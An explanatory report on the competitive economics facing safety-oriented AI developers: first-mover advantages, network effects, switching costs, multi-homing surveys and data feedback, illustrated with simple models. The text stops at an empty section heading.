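# Can safety-oriented AI firms survive first-mover advantages and network effects?

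## How could an early lead shut a safety-oriented firm out of the market?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models compete for customers, computing power, researchers and investors. Some say they give up speed or sales to make their models less dangerous, by testing longer before a release, holding back finished models, or turning away customers whose plans worry them. A rival that skips these steps can reach the market sooner. Economists and management scholars have argued for decades over whether this gives a firm a lasting advantage. If it does in AI, competition may drive out the most careful developers.

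### The layers of the AI market

AI reaches its users through four layers of suppliers, and the firms in each layer buy from the one below. The bottom layer is the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and NVIDIA is their main seller. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, more than double that of a year earlier. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units, and has begun to supply them to other companies' data centres. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) describes Google's deals through Oracle and Crux AI.

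Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the capacity. The research firm Synergy put this market at $167.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services held 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The next largest were Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each, SpaceX (including its AI business xAI) with 3%, and CoreWeave, which specialises in computing for AI, with 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

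Model developers rent that capacity, or build their own, to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that other companies build many applications on. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The main developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, along with Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Zhipu. People use these models through applications, which include the developers' own chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini, whose app has reached a billion users) and the many products, such as coding assistants, that other companies build on these models.

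The layers overlap, and Google sells in all four. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, both of which make models that compete with Claude. The OECD sees the danger to competition mainly in chips, data and data centres. It regards the market for models as lively, with new entrants still arriving, according to *Empresas aumentan inversión en infraestructura nube por IA en 2026* (Pulso, 2026). A model developer can therefore have many competitors and still depend on very few suppliers.

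### What makes a firm safety-oriented

A safety-oriented firm is a developer that accepts a cost in speed, money or customers to reduce the risk of harm from its models. Mission statements cost nothing, so the definition needs tests that an outsider can apply. Four seem usable, and none is clean:

- **Resources spent on safety.** How much staff time and computing power goes to safety work? Outsiders mostly depend on the firm's own figures. Some of this work also improves the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell.
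- **Releases delayed.** Has the firm held back a finished model while rivals shipped theirs? A firm that is short of computing power can pass off an ordinary delay as caution.
- **Business refused.** Which contracts, customers or uses has it turned down? This is harder to fake, because the disappointed customer usually knows what the firm gave up.
- **Commitments that bind.** Has the firm tied its own hands, by law, contract or ownership, so that it cannot drop a precaution once the precaution becomes expensive? A published policy that the firm can rewrite next year scores low.

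Anthropic shows how hard it can be to judge whether a commitment is binding. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, elects most of the board. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give US regulators before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reports that the founders hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the structure protects the company's purpose from outside shareholders far better than from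 its founders changing their minds.

Firms call themselves safety-oriented, and others dispute the label. Anthropic's founders describe the company as "deeply values-driven" in a letter to investors, quoted by Boston 25 News in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Elsewhere in the filing, the company promises a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), but concedes that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. thezvi complains instead that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices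 for safety. Some of this is typical of companies about to sell shares, which list every risk their lawyers can think of and try to look like ordinary businesses.

The dispute over the label also predates the filing. OpenAI was founded in 2015 with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, benefits all of humanity. According to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly market-oriented direction.

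### How an early lead can last

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit that a firm gets from entering a market before its rivals. Every pioneer has the market to itself for a while, but that lead lasts only if something stops followers from catching up. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First‐mover advantages* (1988) surveyed the theory and evidence on what stops them, and the three mechanisms it identified remain the usual starting point.

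One mechanism is technological leadership. The early firm gains experience that lowers its costs or improves its product, or it wins a race for a patent or a discovery. The nearest equivalent in AI is the know-how that engineers gain by training several generations of large models. Another mechanism is pre-emption, in which the early firm secures scarce assets before others can. Lieberman and Montgomery had in mind physical resources and other inputs to production; an AI developer would want chips, sites with an electricity supply, and experienced researchers. A third is switching costs, the money, effort or stored information a customer loses by changing supplier. A company that has written its software around one developer's model must adjust and retest that software before moving to another, and a person who changes chatbots may leave years of conversations behind.

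Lieberman and Montgomery also pointed out drawbacks of pioneering. Pioneers bear start-up costs that followers avoid, and new technology can make the pioneer's product obsolete, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip*. These drawbacks matter a good deal for a cautious developer, because a firm that waits loses less if it can learn from the pioneer without spending much. Their article was a guide for later research and contained no new data, so it can suggest what to examine in the AI market but is not evidence about that market.

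A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as with the telephone, or as outside companies make more complementary products for it, as with smartphones and their apps. Data feedback has a similar result. A chatbot's users may gain nothing directly from one another, but their usage produces data that improve the chatbot, and a better chatbot attracts more usage.

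Economies of scale mean that a firm's average cost falls as output grows, because it spreads its fixed costs over more units. Training is the largest fixed cost of a foundation model. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model must recover $100 from each of 10 million subscribers, but only $10 from each of 100 million. A market tips when self-reinforcing advantages give one firm most of the market. Tipping is less likely when customers use several competing suppliers at once, which is called multi-homing.

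The economists Korinek and Vipra concluded in November 2024 that economies of scale and scope (savings from using one model for many purposes) might concentrate the market for foundation models. One of their two main worries was that the market would tip towards a dominant firm. They also judged the leading models to be close substitutes, yet OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue, which they attributed to its being first. A firm can apparently keep a large lead in customers without a large lead in technology. The argument that an early lead could shut out rivals depends mostly on the lead in customers, because their spending pays for the next model.

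### The exclusion argument

According to the argument that competition will drive out careful developers, precautions delay a firm, and the delay loses it users, data and revenue. With fewer users and less money, the firm builds a weaker next model, which loses it more users. Eventually it exits, sells itself to a rival, or drops its precautions to keep up.

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. The report, written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and so risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It treats this as a market failure. Many of the harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer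 nor its customers, so a developer that prevents those harms pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The report adds that governments may face the same pressure if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

Caution may also go unrewarded because a careful firm could pay for its own precautions and still suffer from a competitor's carelessness. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident with any frontier model, including a rival's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry.

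Bengio and colleagues word these claims tentatively, using "may" and "risks". They argue that a cautious firm could lose market share, but not that the loss compounds or that the firm disappears. Those further claims need their own support, and each step in the argument holds only under certain conditions.

Safety work can put a firm behind its rivals only if it delays the release, and tests that run while engineers finish the product don't delay it. If a law or a demanding customer makes every developer run the same tests, nobody falls behind. A developer that is six months ahead can also spend two of those months on testing and still launch first.

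A firm that delays a release as a precaution loses users, data and revenue only if customers care more about the date than the precaution and are choosing a supplier during the weeks when the firm has nothing new to offer. Customers who use several suppliers may add the late model when it arrives. Some buyers might pay extra for a supplier they trust, in which case the delay could earn back part of the lost revenue.

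An early lead shuts a firm out mainly by compounding, as an invented example shows. Suppose two developers of equal size each grow by 10% a month, and one of them stands still for three months while it tests a model. Its rival is now about 33% larger. If both go back to growing at 10%, the rival stays 33% larger, a lasting disadvantage that the cautious firm can survive. If being larger lets the rival grow at 11%, its lead widens to about 65% after two years and keeps widening. If the smaller firm grows at 11% instead, perhaps because it can copy what worked, it catches up in about 32 months. The same delay can therefore lead to exclusion, a fixed handicap or a full recovery, depending on which firm, if either, grows one percentage point faster each month.

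Network effects, data feedback, switching costs and economies of scale could all give the larger firm that extra point. So could better access to chips, if cloud companies favour their biggest customers or their own models. Outside capital can help the smaller firm instead, because investors will fund a firm with lower sales if they expect it to grow. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of that year.

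Losses lead to exit, sale or surrender only if the firm has no tolerable smaller business to fall back on, no funder willing to cover its losses, and managers who would rather abandon a precaution than shrink. If the firm's commitments are binding, it cannot save itself by dropping them, so it faces exit or decline. If they are loose, it will probably relax them well before it fails.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about itself. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company says that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its own models to speed up the building of the next ones, and that it will not slow development unilaterally. This is evidence that managers at a firm with a safety mission believe the argument and act on it, but much weaker evidence that the argument is correct, since the belief is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down.

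### Three different fates

People who worry that safety-oriented firms cannot survive may have different outcomes in mind. A firm is shut out of the market if it closes, or if a rival buys it and ends its precautions. A firm can also survive at a small size, selling to customers who value its care. It might still publish research and show that a precaution is workable, but training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would probably have to stop building them and would then lose most of its influence over how the leading developers behave.

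The firm may also survive by becoming like its rivals. This is the hardest of the three outcomes to see from outside, because the name, the mission statement and many of the staff stay the same while the firm drops its precautions one at a time, each for a reason that sounds sensible at the time. Sales figures don't reveal the change. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it is neither shut out nor small, but that figure doesn't show whether it has kept its precautions. Finding out requires applying the four tests to the same firm at two dates and comparing the results.

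## How strong are network effects and switching costs in AI?

A faster rival's head start compounds only if its product becomes more attractive as it grows (a network effect) or if its customers find it hard to leave (a switching cost). A market can have either without the other. Payroll software, for example, has almost no network effects but is hard for companies to replace.

### Direct and indirect network effects

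A network effect is direct when the benefit comes from other users and indirect when it comes from complementary products. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes the winner-take-all pattern of digital platforms to both kinds.

A chatbot that one person uses alone has almost no direct network effect. Someone who asks Claude to check a contract gets the same answer whether Claude has ten million users or a billion. In *Contested Ground* (2025), Asoni, Farronato and colleagues argue on these grounds that generative AI has not shown the self-reinforcing growth of social media. They add that developers charge for their better models, whereas search engines and social networks cost their users nothing, so a newcomer in AI can still undercut the leader. Three of the four authors have advised technology companies on antitrust questions in AI, and the fourth later joined an advisory council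 at Anthropic. But Korinek and Vipra, who worry far more about concentration, also judged network effects weaker than in social media, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking summary of their paper.

When a team keeps its projects, files and instructions in an AI product's shared workspace, each colleague who joins makes the product more useful to the rest. Users outside the company add very little to this benefit. The effect can push a whole company onto one product while another company chooses a different one, so it need not tip the market toward a single product.

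Indirect network effects matter more for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using outside tools. An agent is more useful if it can reach a company's email, databases and accounting software, and outside developers will write those connections first for the platform with the most customers. A common standard weakens this effect, because a connection written for one platform also works on its rivals. The main such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lowers switching costs for the connections themselves, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), but the products that host them still tie the choice of model, the login system and the user interface partly to one supplier.

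AI may also weaken network effects by making complementary products cheap to produce. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, agents can fill an empty network at almost no cost, so a network protects its owner only if its participants are hard to simulate and hard to move elsewhere. By that test, a library of plug-ins would offer little protection if a rival's coding agents could rewrite it in a week.

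### When a lead tips the market

The classic source on network effects is Katz and Shapiro (1985), who called them network externalities. Arthur (1989) showed how chance events early in a market can decide which product wins. As *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) summarises the theory, positive feedback creates several possible end states, and the market's history determines which one it reaches. Schrepel and Pentland applied this to AI in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023). They expected makers of general-purpose chatbots to compete for the whole market, and thought random events and early advantages could turn into lasting dominance.

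How strong does the feedback have to be? Suppose two products compete, and product A has a share s of the customers while product B has 1 − s. Customers choose again in each round, and A's new share is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δq + b(2s − 1)) / σ))

The s on the right is A's share in the previous round, and exp is the exponential function. Δq is how much better A is than B, b is the strength of the network effect, and σ is the spread of customers' tastes. A's lead is 2s − 1, which is 0 at an even split and 1 if A has every customer. If σ is large, customers' tastes differ so much that neither quality nor popularity sways many of them.

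When the products are equally good and the split is nearly even, each round multiplies a small lead by b/(2σ). This is because an extra percentage point of share adds 2b points to A's appeal, and near an even split each point of appeal adds 1/(4σ) percentage points of share. A small lead therefore fades if b is below 2σ and grows if b is above 2σ, in which case an even split cannot last.

Now suppose B, the cautious firm, delays a release for testing. Its product is worse than A's by 0.5 for one round, then equal again. With σ = 1, A's share changes as follows.

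| Round | Weak network effect (b = 1) | Strong network effect (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (B is late) | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 56% | 68% |
| 3 | 53% | 74% |
| 4 | 52% | 81% |
| 5 | 51% | 87% |
| Long run | 50% | 93% |

With the weak effect, B loses some sales for a few rounds and then recovers to half the market. Even if A began with 93% of the market, its share would fall to 70%, then 60%, then 55%. With the strong effect, B loses nearly the whole market after the same short delay, although its product is as good as A's from the second round onwards.

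Being slightly better isn't enough for B to overtake A either. As B's quality edge rises from zero to about 0.41, A's share falls from 93% to about 79%. At that share s(1 − s) = σ/2b, and below it each customer who leaves A causes more than one other to leave. With any larger edge, B takes roughly 96% of the market. Without a network effect, an edge of 0.41 would give B about 60% of customers, so a product that most customers would choose on its merits can be stuck with about a fifth of the market or less.

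Which case AI resembles depends on b and σ, which we have to judge from indirect signs. For a chatbot used alone, b looks close to zero. Shared connection standards reduce b for agents, and so does multi-homing, because a customer who uses both products benefits from both networks.

Users' preferences also seem to vary widely. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. No model led in every kind of task, and models with similar test scores led in different tasks. Programmers chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose weaker and cheaper ones.

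This evidence puts the market for models well on the b = 1 side, where a cautious firm recovers from a delay. Agent platforms and shared workspaces are harder to classify. Schrepel and Pentland's more pessimistic forecast relied largely on models learning from their users, which would raise b if that learning is strong.

### What a customer loses by leaving

Switching costs help a firm keep its customers but not attract new ones, so fast growth reduces the share of the market they protect. Suppose a leader starts with every customer and never loses one, and the market doubles each year. If new customers split evenly between the leader and its rivals, the leader's share is 75% after one year, 63% after two and 56% after three. A cautious firm that delays in a young market mainly loses the customers who choose during the delay, and if switching costs are high, it may not be able to win them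 later.

Losing stored memory and chat history is the most personal of these switching costs. A chatbot that remembers its user's job and writing style gives better answers than a rival that starts without that information, unless the old supplier exports it, by choice or because a portability rule requires it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* lists persistent memory and supplier-hosted databases among the things that raise switching costs.

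*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured what it costs a company that uses a model through its programming interface (API) to move a long history to another supplier. Suppliers charge much less to reread text they have recently processed, because they keep the processed version in a cache. The test compared a DeepSeek model that had the history cached with a Qwen model, from another supplier, that did not. For a history of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers charge), sending it to Qwen cost about 25 times as much as staying with DeepSeek, but 44% less than sending it to DeepSeek without the cache. The extra cost of moving is therefore only the lost cache discount, and the new supplier gives its own discount from the second request on. The test covered only two low-priced models, but it suggests that the price of moving the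 text itself is a small obstacle to switching.

Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do, are a bigger switching cost. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveys large companies' technology buyers every year. Its 2025 report, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), quotes an executive who said that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time. Companies also build test suites around one model's behavior and have to redo them for another. Prompts are still easier to move than a fine-tuned model, which a company has trained further on its own data. Wang and colleagues found that companies were fine-tuning less, partly for that reason, and this has made it somewhat easier for customers to leave.

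Agent frameworks can add to switching costs. A company that runs many agents needs software to decide which agent runs when, what each can access, and what happens when a step fails. If that software belongs to the model's developer, a company that changes models may also have to rebuild its permissions and error handling.

Unlike the other switching costs, security approval happens only once for each supplier. The same 2025 survey found that companies had come to buy models much as they buy other business software, with checklists and close attention to security. A developer that arrives late has to get through this process when its rivals have already been approved. But once a company has approved several suppliers, it can move work between them without a new review.

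Defaults and bundling keep customers because staying takes no effort. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) found in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that 65% of the companies in the 2026 round preferred products from established suppliers when available, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft sells alongside its office software, was the leading chat product in these companies, although ChatGPT had narrowed the gap. Established suppliers gained this advantage through decades of selling other software, and moving first in AI contributed little to it. Independent developers face this disadvantage whether they are careful or hasty.

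### How many suppliers customers use

Most surveys find that a large majority of customers keep several AI suppliers, which suggests that switching is not very expensive. In the 2026 a16z survey of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The 81% includes models that a company is only testing. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, and the survey firm picked respondents from its own database without random sampling, which probably favours companies that are ahead in using AI.

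Two other surveys produced similar figures. Asoni and colleagues found that 80.4% of organisations using generative AI relied on more than one underlying model, and 38.4% on four or more. They surveyed a Harvard institute's mailing list, and only 0.5% of the people on it gave usable answers. Among individuals, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82.4% of 170 respondents had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. They recruited mostly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity, where people try new tools for fun, so their conclusion that switching costs are negligible is too strong for the general public. In the same survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit, but it could equally be that people who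 like their first tool see no reason to leave it.

Firms that use several AI models may still rely mostly on one. Demirer and colleagues, using data on each firm's use of each model on Azure, found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Yet most of these firms gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, and the researchers conclude that firms were mostly experimenting. Azure offered hardly any widely used models except OpenAI's in that period, so the data cannot show how firms divided their work between competing developers. The data do suggest that counting the models firms use overstates how freely they move work between them.

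Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a similar gap for agent platforms from an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Of the 75 organisations with OpenAI's platform, 52 used it as their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) with Anthropic's. The margins of sampling error, about 10 and 14 percentage points, are too small to explain the difference. However, the respondents chose to take part, and the survey's leading platform has changed with its sample. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. The figures are better evidence that companies try several platforms and build on one than that OpenAI has won the market.

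Customers can switch models easily on OpenRouter. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks three model launches there between January and April 2025 and finds that customers took up each new model within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell sharply, while usage of competing models did not obviously fall. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking customers from other models, which Fradkin reads as a sign that it expanded the market. Usage in all four applications he examined was spread across several models. This is limited evidence of multi-homing, in which individual customers use several models, because each application's total combines many people who may each be loyal to one model.

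Fradkin also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9%, compared with 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning). He suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test didn't measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. Switching costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenRouter customers can change models with very little work.

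A larger study of OpenRouter traffic, *State of AI* (2026), found that most groups of new users drifted away within months, with a few exceptions. About 40% of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May, were still active in the fifth month. The study's explanation is that these models were the first to do some valuable job well enough, and that users then built their systems around them. Its evidence is retention curves, which show who stayed but not why. Some DeepSeek users left and came back after trying other models, and they would have had less reason to experiment if switching were difficult. If the explanation is right, a cautious developer loses lasting customers when a rival is first to make a task possible, but loses much less when a rival is first with only a slightly better model.

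OpenRouter's records overrepresent customers who want to switch easily, because its business is to make switching easy. The records exclude ChatGPT's own app and the contracts that large companies negotiate directly with AI developers, where customers are probably less likely to switch.

### Where lock-in may be growing

In 2024, most large companies designed their AI applications so that they could switch models, according to the 2025 a16z survey. Wang and colleagues report that agents were already making this harder. In a task with many steps, a new model that behaves differently at one step can disrupt all the later ones, so the company has to retest the whole chain. The 2026 survey found that many companies were still running older OpenAI models that they had adopted early and that worked well enough, and it interprets this as a sign of rising switching costs.

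Companies are also deciding who will run the software that coordinates their agents. In VentureBeat's August survey, 26% of 169 organisations expected a model developer to run it by the end of 2026, and 33% expected a mixture of the developer's software and outside tools. Their top worry about giving a developer this role was inflexibility across models and tools, at 28%. Lock-in, which is much the same concern, ranked fourth at 16%.

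*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that switching costs slow customers down but don't stop them when the price difference is large enough. It gives the example of the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save money. Better coding agents may also make switching easier by doing more of the rewriting and retesting it requires.

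For safety-oriented firms, the growth of agents makes the timing of a delay more important. A company choosing a platform this year may keep it for several, so a developer that is absent during that choice could lose more than a few months of sales. In August 2026, 36 of the 121 organisations considering new platforms named Anthropic, almost as many as the 45 that already used its platform, so a long delay could now lose it many potential customers. The same switching costs would help Anthropic keep companies that have already built agents on Claude, even if it held back its next model for longer testing. They would not protect a careful newcomer with no existing customers.

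## Does data from users give early leaders a lasting edge?

Schrepel and Pentland's forecast that a few firms would dominate general-purpose chatbots relies on strong data feedback. A developer that releases late has fewer conversations to train on. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much models improve from usage and how long the improvement lasts.

### How usage becomes training data

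The developer starts by logging what users do. Some signals are explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or an edited reply. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, counted these among the signals that chatbot makers had learned to collect. Others are implicit, such as a complaint or a reworded question. Coding tools produce especially clear records, because the log of a finished task includes the request, the model's steps and whether the programmer kept the code.

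The developer then filters the logs, since a model would learn nothing new from most conversations, and often pays people to label or correct what remains. It can train the model to copy the good answers, and it can also turn the signals into scores for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Users of the updated model then produce the next batch of logs.

Some developers have reported retraining their models on user data at scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a conversational model whose makers logged millions of real chats, selected useful samples and retrained the model in repeated cycles, largely to make it more engaging. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live interactions with programmers and can produce a new version every five hours.

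*Who will provide AI to the world?*, written by Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, argued that data feedback would concentrate the market only if models learned from their users and improved fast enough for users to notice. Developers were then updating their chatbots every few weeks, which they thought might be too slow. Cursor's five-hour cycle removes that obstacle for at least one product.

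Privacy terms and contracts prevent developers from training on much of this data. Consumer terms differ, but many let users opt out of training on their chats. Business contracts are usually stricter. Hagiu describes customised business versions of ChatGPT that improve as a company's employees use them, without passing the data or what they learn from it to the general model. An early lead among business customers may therefore give a developer loyal customers but little data for its next general model.

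### Learning from everyone and learning from one customer

In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish two kinds of learning. With across-user learning, a firm pools data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone, as Google Maps does when it predicts traffic. With within-user learning, the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits. A chatbot can do both, by training on pooled conversations and by remembering each user's preferences.

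Across-user learning protects a leader by improving its product even for people who have never used it. Within-user learning protects it only with existing customers, who would have to teach a new supplier from scratch. This switching cost grows with use, but it gives the leader no advantage with first-time buyers, so a cautious developer that arrives late can still compete equally for them if its rivals learn only within users.

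In the working-paper version, Hagiu and Wright (2020) model two firms that compete on price over many periods. A product's value is its basic quality plus what the firm has learned from past customers, and this learning eventually reaches a ceiling. Once both firms have reached their ceilings, the one with the more valuable product wins, regardless of which started first. A newcomer with less data can also overtake the leader before then, if it will eventually get more value from data and can afford to charge low prices while it learns.

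Suppose the leader's product is worth $15 a month to each customer and has stopped improving. A newcomer's product is worth $10, gains $2 from each month's data and levels off at $18. If the leader sells at cost, the newcomer must sell $5 below cost in the first month, $3 below in the second and $1 below in the third. It earns $1 in the fourth month and $3 a month after that, recovering its losses by the seventh month. The leader's data advantage therefore costs the newcomer $9 per customer up front. A firm with patient investors can pay that, but others may never get started, even if their product would have become better than the leader's.

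In Hagiu and Wright's model, the same firm wins whether a customer's data improves the product for all users (across-user learning) or only for that customer (within-user learning), but the winner earns less from within-user learning. Customers who expect to become dependent on one supplier benefit from having a strong alternative, so the winner has to offer them lower prices.

Latecomers face a harder task when a product learns both from each customer's own use and from everyone else's than when it learns in only one of these ways. Customers know they will become attached to whichever product they choose, so they want the one that others will also choose, because it will improve fastest. Their expectations about what others will choose can then decide the winner, even if the product is free. In a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright still judged network effects from data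 to be usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

### When a data lead grows and when it fades

Data also lose value with age, because users' questions change and newer models no longer make the mistakes that old logs would correct. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build this into a formal model, in which a firm's stock of useful data D changes over time t according to

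dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Q is the firm's usage, η is the rate at which it turns usage into good training data, and μ is the rate at which the data lose value. If two firms have equal usage from now on, they add data at the same rate, and any gap between their stocks shrinks in proportion to e^(−μt). At μ = 0.7 a year, half of an initial lead is gone after one year, three-quarters after two and 88% after three. In the long run, a firm's data stock D settles at ηQ/μ, so a firm with twice its rival's usage ends up with twice the data, regardless of which started first.

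A short delay therefore does little damage unless it changes usage permanently. If μ = 0.7 and a cautious firm loses a fifth of its usage for three months, its stock falls about 3% below where it would have been. A year after its usage recovers, the shortfall is under 2%.

The danger is that usage does not recover, because the rival used its extra data to build a better model. Zhang and Zhang calculate when this loop becomes strong enough to destroy a market of several similar firms. Their condition for a single winner is

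(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to a more capable model, and N is the number of firms. γ(1 − α) measures how much extra data improves a model. It rises with returns to scale (γ) and falls as computing power matters more relative to data (α). Zhang and Zhang treat δ, the extra speed at which a lagging firm's model loses its commercial value, as the force that keeps the firms close together.

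The result can be summarised as a threshold for η/μ, the ratio of data collection to data decay. In a simulation with four firms, the threshold was about 1.5. A firm that started with 10% more data took the whole market when the ratio was above the threshold, but when it was below, that firm lost its lead and all four ended with equal shares.

There are good reasons not to rely on the figure of 1.5. Zhang and Zhang did not estimate η/μ from market data, and they set its normal value at 1.2 because that was below the threshold. Their formula also conflicts with their simulation. Since D settles at ηQ/μ, the first term in the condition equals 1, so η/μ drops out. With their values for the other terms, the left side is about 1.58 and δ is 0.6, so the formula predicts a single winner even where the simulation produced four equal firms. The role of δ is also doubtful, because a penalty that makes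 weaker firms lose value faster should widen the gaps between firms, as it does elsewhere in the paper. The model offers a useful argument that decay can protect competition, but we cannot use it to determine which side of the threshold the AI market is on.

Data feedback can also help a developer through the companies that build on its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an established developer, an application company that adapts its model, and a rival developer that arrives later. As the application company serves users, it learns to adapt the established model more cheaply. The underlying quality of that model stays fixed, so the learning belongs to the application company and works like a switching cost.

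The established developer also decides how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and freedom to modify the model it offers. Openness encourages companies to build on its model, but some of what it publishes also makes a rival's model easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues find conditions under which the best degree of openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger:

- **Weak learning.** Keeping the application company would cost too much, so the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the company will leave when the rival arrives.
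- **Moderate learning.** Keeping it becomes worthwhile. The developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness, which makes switching harder.
- **Strong learning.** The developer cuts its fee and opens up again, though not completely, because the experience that the application company builds up is enough to keep it.

On this account, a cautious developer that arrives late wins the application company as a customer only when learning is weak. The developer's chances improve if the company can apply its experience to a new model. A coding company might be able to do this if it has learned mostly about its users rather than one model's quirks.

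### What measurements show

Cursor has published some of the few direct measurements of how training on user data affects a live product. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, training on user interactions raised the rate at which programmers kept the model's edits by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response times by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures. They show a modest benefit, but not how much smaller it would have been with half as many users.

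*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) compared training on feedback from real users with training on simulated feedback. Real feedback improved scores on tests of following instructions and general helpfulness, but barely changed scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic questions. The paper's explanation is that the real conversations contained few such tasks. If so, having more chat users may make a firm's assistant more helpful but not much more knowledgeable.

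Some user feedback may not help at all. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who had a large model rewrite its answers using what users had said about them. Answers written from scratch without the feedback scored better. However, an automated model scored the answers, and its scores may not have reflected what the users wanted. The 2026 paper is more optimistic about the value of users' comments.

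None of these experiments measures how much better a model gets when its developer has ten times as many users, which is what matters most for competition. ICLE, a law and economics centre sceptical of treating data as a barrier to entry, calls the empirical evidence for data network effects scant. The best evidence comes from search, a related market. Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches, and that personal data are particularly valuable.

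Radsch's *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) treats Google's illegal search monopoly as a warning for AI. She argues that power comes increasingly from controlling future flows of data, and less from owning a large stock of it. The decay equation supports her, since a firm that keeps its usage lead keeps replacing its old data. But search has unusually good feedback, because every click immediately shows which result the user wanted. Hagiu counts Google's search engine among the rare products with naturally strong feedback, whereas makers of language models have had to design ways to collect it.

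### Ways around a data lead

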